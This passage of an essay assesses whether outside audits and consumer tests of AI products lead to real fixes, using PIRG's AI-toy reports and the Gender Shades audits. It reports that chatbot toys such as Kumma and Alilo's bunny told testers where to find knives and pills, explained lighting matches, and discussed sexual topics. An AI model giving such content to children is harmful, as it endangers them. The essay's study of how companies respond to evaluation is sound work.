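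The comparison still has a gap because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Kairos's error rate in 2018 was about the same as Microsoft's in 2017, but Kairos might have improved from a much worse rate or not changed at all. Its 2018 result was also close enough to IBM's that, with only 271 photographs, chance could explain the difference. The named companies were also not chosen at random. The case for crediting the audit is therefore good for Microsoft and Face++ but weaker for IBM.

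Amazon correctly objected that sorting faces by sex is a different task from recognising a particular person, so the improvement is only limited evidence of reduced harm. When police arrest the wrong man because of a face match, classifying his sex more accurately would not have prevented the arrest. Amazon paused police use of its recognition software in June 2020, but it did so during protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the auditors' work was at most part of the reason.

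### A teddy bear called Kumma

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside and got three working. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model.

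When the testers asked Kumma where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and said it was important to ask an adult for help. It also told them where to look for pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, comparing the strike to "a tiny guitar strum". In conversations of up to an hour, it discussed sex in detail and introduced ideas the testers hadn't mentioned, including sexual role play. The other two working toys, Curio's Grok and the Miko 3 robot, refused most such questions, though Miko 3 told a user presented as five years old where to find matches.

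PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma, then put it back on sale after what it called a full week of review (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*). The review was short, but the changes seem to have been real. By mid-December, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained matches or sexual practices (Harding, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, 2025). When PIRG tested the bear again for its 2026 report, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

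PIRG has a strong claim to credit for this. OpenAI already had rules about minors and told PIRG that it monitored its service for violations, but it announced the suspension only after PIRG published. AI toys in general had not become safe by late 2026. GoLabs' AI Panda, which was not among the four toys in the 2025 report, gave PIRG's testers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Like Amazon's software in 2018, the panda is evidence that the whole industry had not simply improved.

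Nobody can calculate how much safer Kumma became, because PIRG published examples instead of failure rates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the toys don't always give the same answer to the same question.

### A bunny that failed twice

Publication did much less to change another toy. In December 2025 PIRG reported that a plastic bunny made by Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, would discuss sexual fetishes. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as 3. The company told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but in PIRG's 2026 tests the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. Daily Voice reports that the bunny also told testers where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags, and that its filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

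The difference may be that FoloToy lost its main AI supplier, while nobody with power over Alilo acted. Alilo advertised that its bunny used an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from the company's domain, and was investigating.

Amazon removed Alilo's toys about a year after PIRG first criticised the company's bunny. By December 2, 2026, Amazon had taken down most listings for children's toys with AI chatbots, according to the campaign group Fairplay. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Walmart and Macy's also stopped selling new AI toys for children.

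Amazon acted about two weeks after PIRG released its second round of tests, but NBC News also published its own tests in that time. More than 155 groups and experts also wrote to Amazon and eBay, in a letter Fairplay helped organise, demanding that they stop selling the toys. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Fairplay crediting parents and activists. California had passed a four-year ban on the sale of certain AI companion toys for under-16s, starting on January 1, 2027, and New York passed a similar five-year ban for children of 12 and under in late November (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon would soon have had to stop selling many of these toys in two large states anyway.

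Amazon seems to have reacted to the whole category of toys rather than to each toy's test results. It removed Miko's products along with Alilo's, although PIRG had noted that the Miko 3 robot had become less likely to protest when a tester ended a conversation, and that parents could now switch off its chatbot entirely. A blanket removal protects children from bad toys but gives toy makers less reason to improve theirs.

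PIRG's influence on regulators is harder to trace. In September 2025, two months before PIRG published, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on chatbots' effects on children. In March 2026, two senators urged the Commission to investigate how Mattel and other companies market AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Their request shows that politicians are paying attention, but it doesn't protect anyone unless the Commission acts.

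### Does evaluation protect developers from stronger rules?

Some people who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that a test protects people only if a bad result stops the product, which few laws require. They think companies should have to prove a system is safe, but for now companies can keep selling it until an outsider proves it is dangerous. They also argue that companies can cite their work with respected evaluators as a sign of responsibility, while the evaluators soften their criticism for fear of losing access. In their view, testing also takes money and talented people away from campaigning for laws.

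Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers can't require tests that nobody knows how to run, and that a law requiring tests is easier to pass when someone can already run them. The EU's code of practice supports this argument because it excuses developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

The history of American drug regulation supports both sides in part. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. She needed both the expertise to see what evidence was missing and a law that let her agency refuse approval. Congress later required proof that drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe, but only after the birth defects thalidomide caused in other countries persuaded it to.

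There is some evidence that companies use evaluators to gain legitimacy. When New York passed its ban, Miko defended its robot by telling Giella that PIRG had named it "as a platform with the most consistent safety guardrails". PIRG's lead researcher on AI toys, R.J. Cross, had told the same reporter that putting AI in children's products doesn't make sense. If Miko's robot is safer than its rivals, parents benefit from knowing that, but some may take it to mean that the robot is safe. Anthropic's chief executive likewise compared arrangements like METR's to bank supervision, a role METR says it never claimed.

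There is much less evidence that evaluation delays stronger rules. Two states banned some AI toys within about a year of PIRG's first tests, so testing didn't prevent quick action there. The tobacco industry used voluntary agreements to head off laws, but those were promises by the companies, not tests by outsiders. Evaluation could still delay rules for the most capable AI models, because their developers have far more money for lobbying than toy makers do and more control over what evaluators see.

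Testing can also put the burden of proof on companies instead of the public. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay wanted the toys off sale until independent tests showed they were safe. Under that rule, the company would lose sales until the evidence existed.

### Alarming tests and narrow fixes

Other critics think that tests like PIRG's frighten people with conversations no child would have. Landymore's headline described Kumma as "Getting Caught Telling Kids How to Find Pills and Start Fires", but Kumma was talking to adult researchers. Murray and colleagues were more careful, writing that a child was unlikely to bring up sexual fetishes and that one tester had pursued the subject persistently. PIRG replies that AI toys "shouldn't be capable of having sexually explicit conversations, period". That is a reasonable standard for a teddy bear, regardless of how often children ask about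 sex.

The headlines exaggerated, but there seems to be no study of what parents came to believe after reading them. A survey could ask parents, before and after they read a news report, how often they think such toys give dangerous answers. A false alarm would also do harm. Harding describes how parents had to tell their children that Moxie, an $800 robot companion, would stop talking because its maker had gone out of business. A supplier that cut off a toy because of a misleading test could cause the same distress.

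There is better evidence that companies fix only what evaluators test. The clearest example is still the carmakers that strengthened only the side of the car they expected IIHS to crash, but OpenAI's response to Kumma, which was to suspend one customer, was somewhat similar. In March 2026 PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build or whether it was for children (Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

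OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it uses software to detect harm to minors. Such monitoring might catch a bad toy later, but it had not stopped Kumma from reaching the shops. FoloToy was still advertising access to a newer OpenAI model, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. PIRG couldn't tell which company was right.

Individual products don't show such a clear pattern. Kumma's better behaviour in long chats suggests that FoloToy did more than block a few published questions. The *Gender Shades* follow-up used the same photographs as the original audit, so it can't rule out a fix that works only on those photographs. PIRG could test whether Kumma's fix is similarly narrow by adding questions about other dangers, such as swimming pools.
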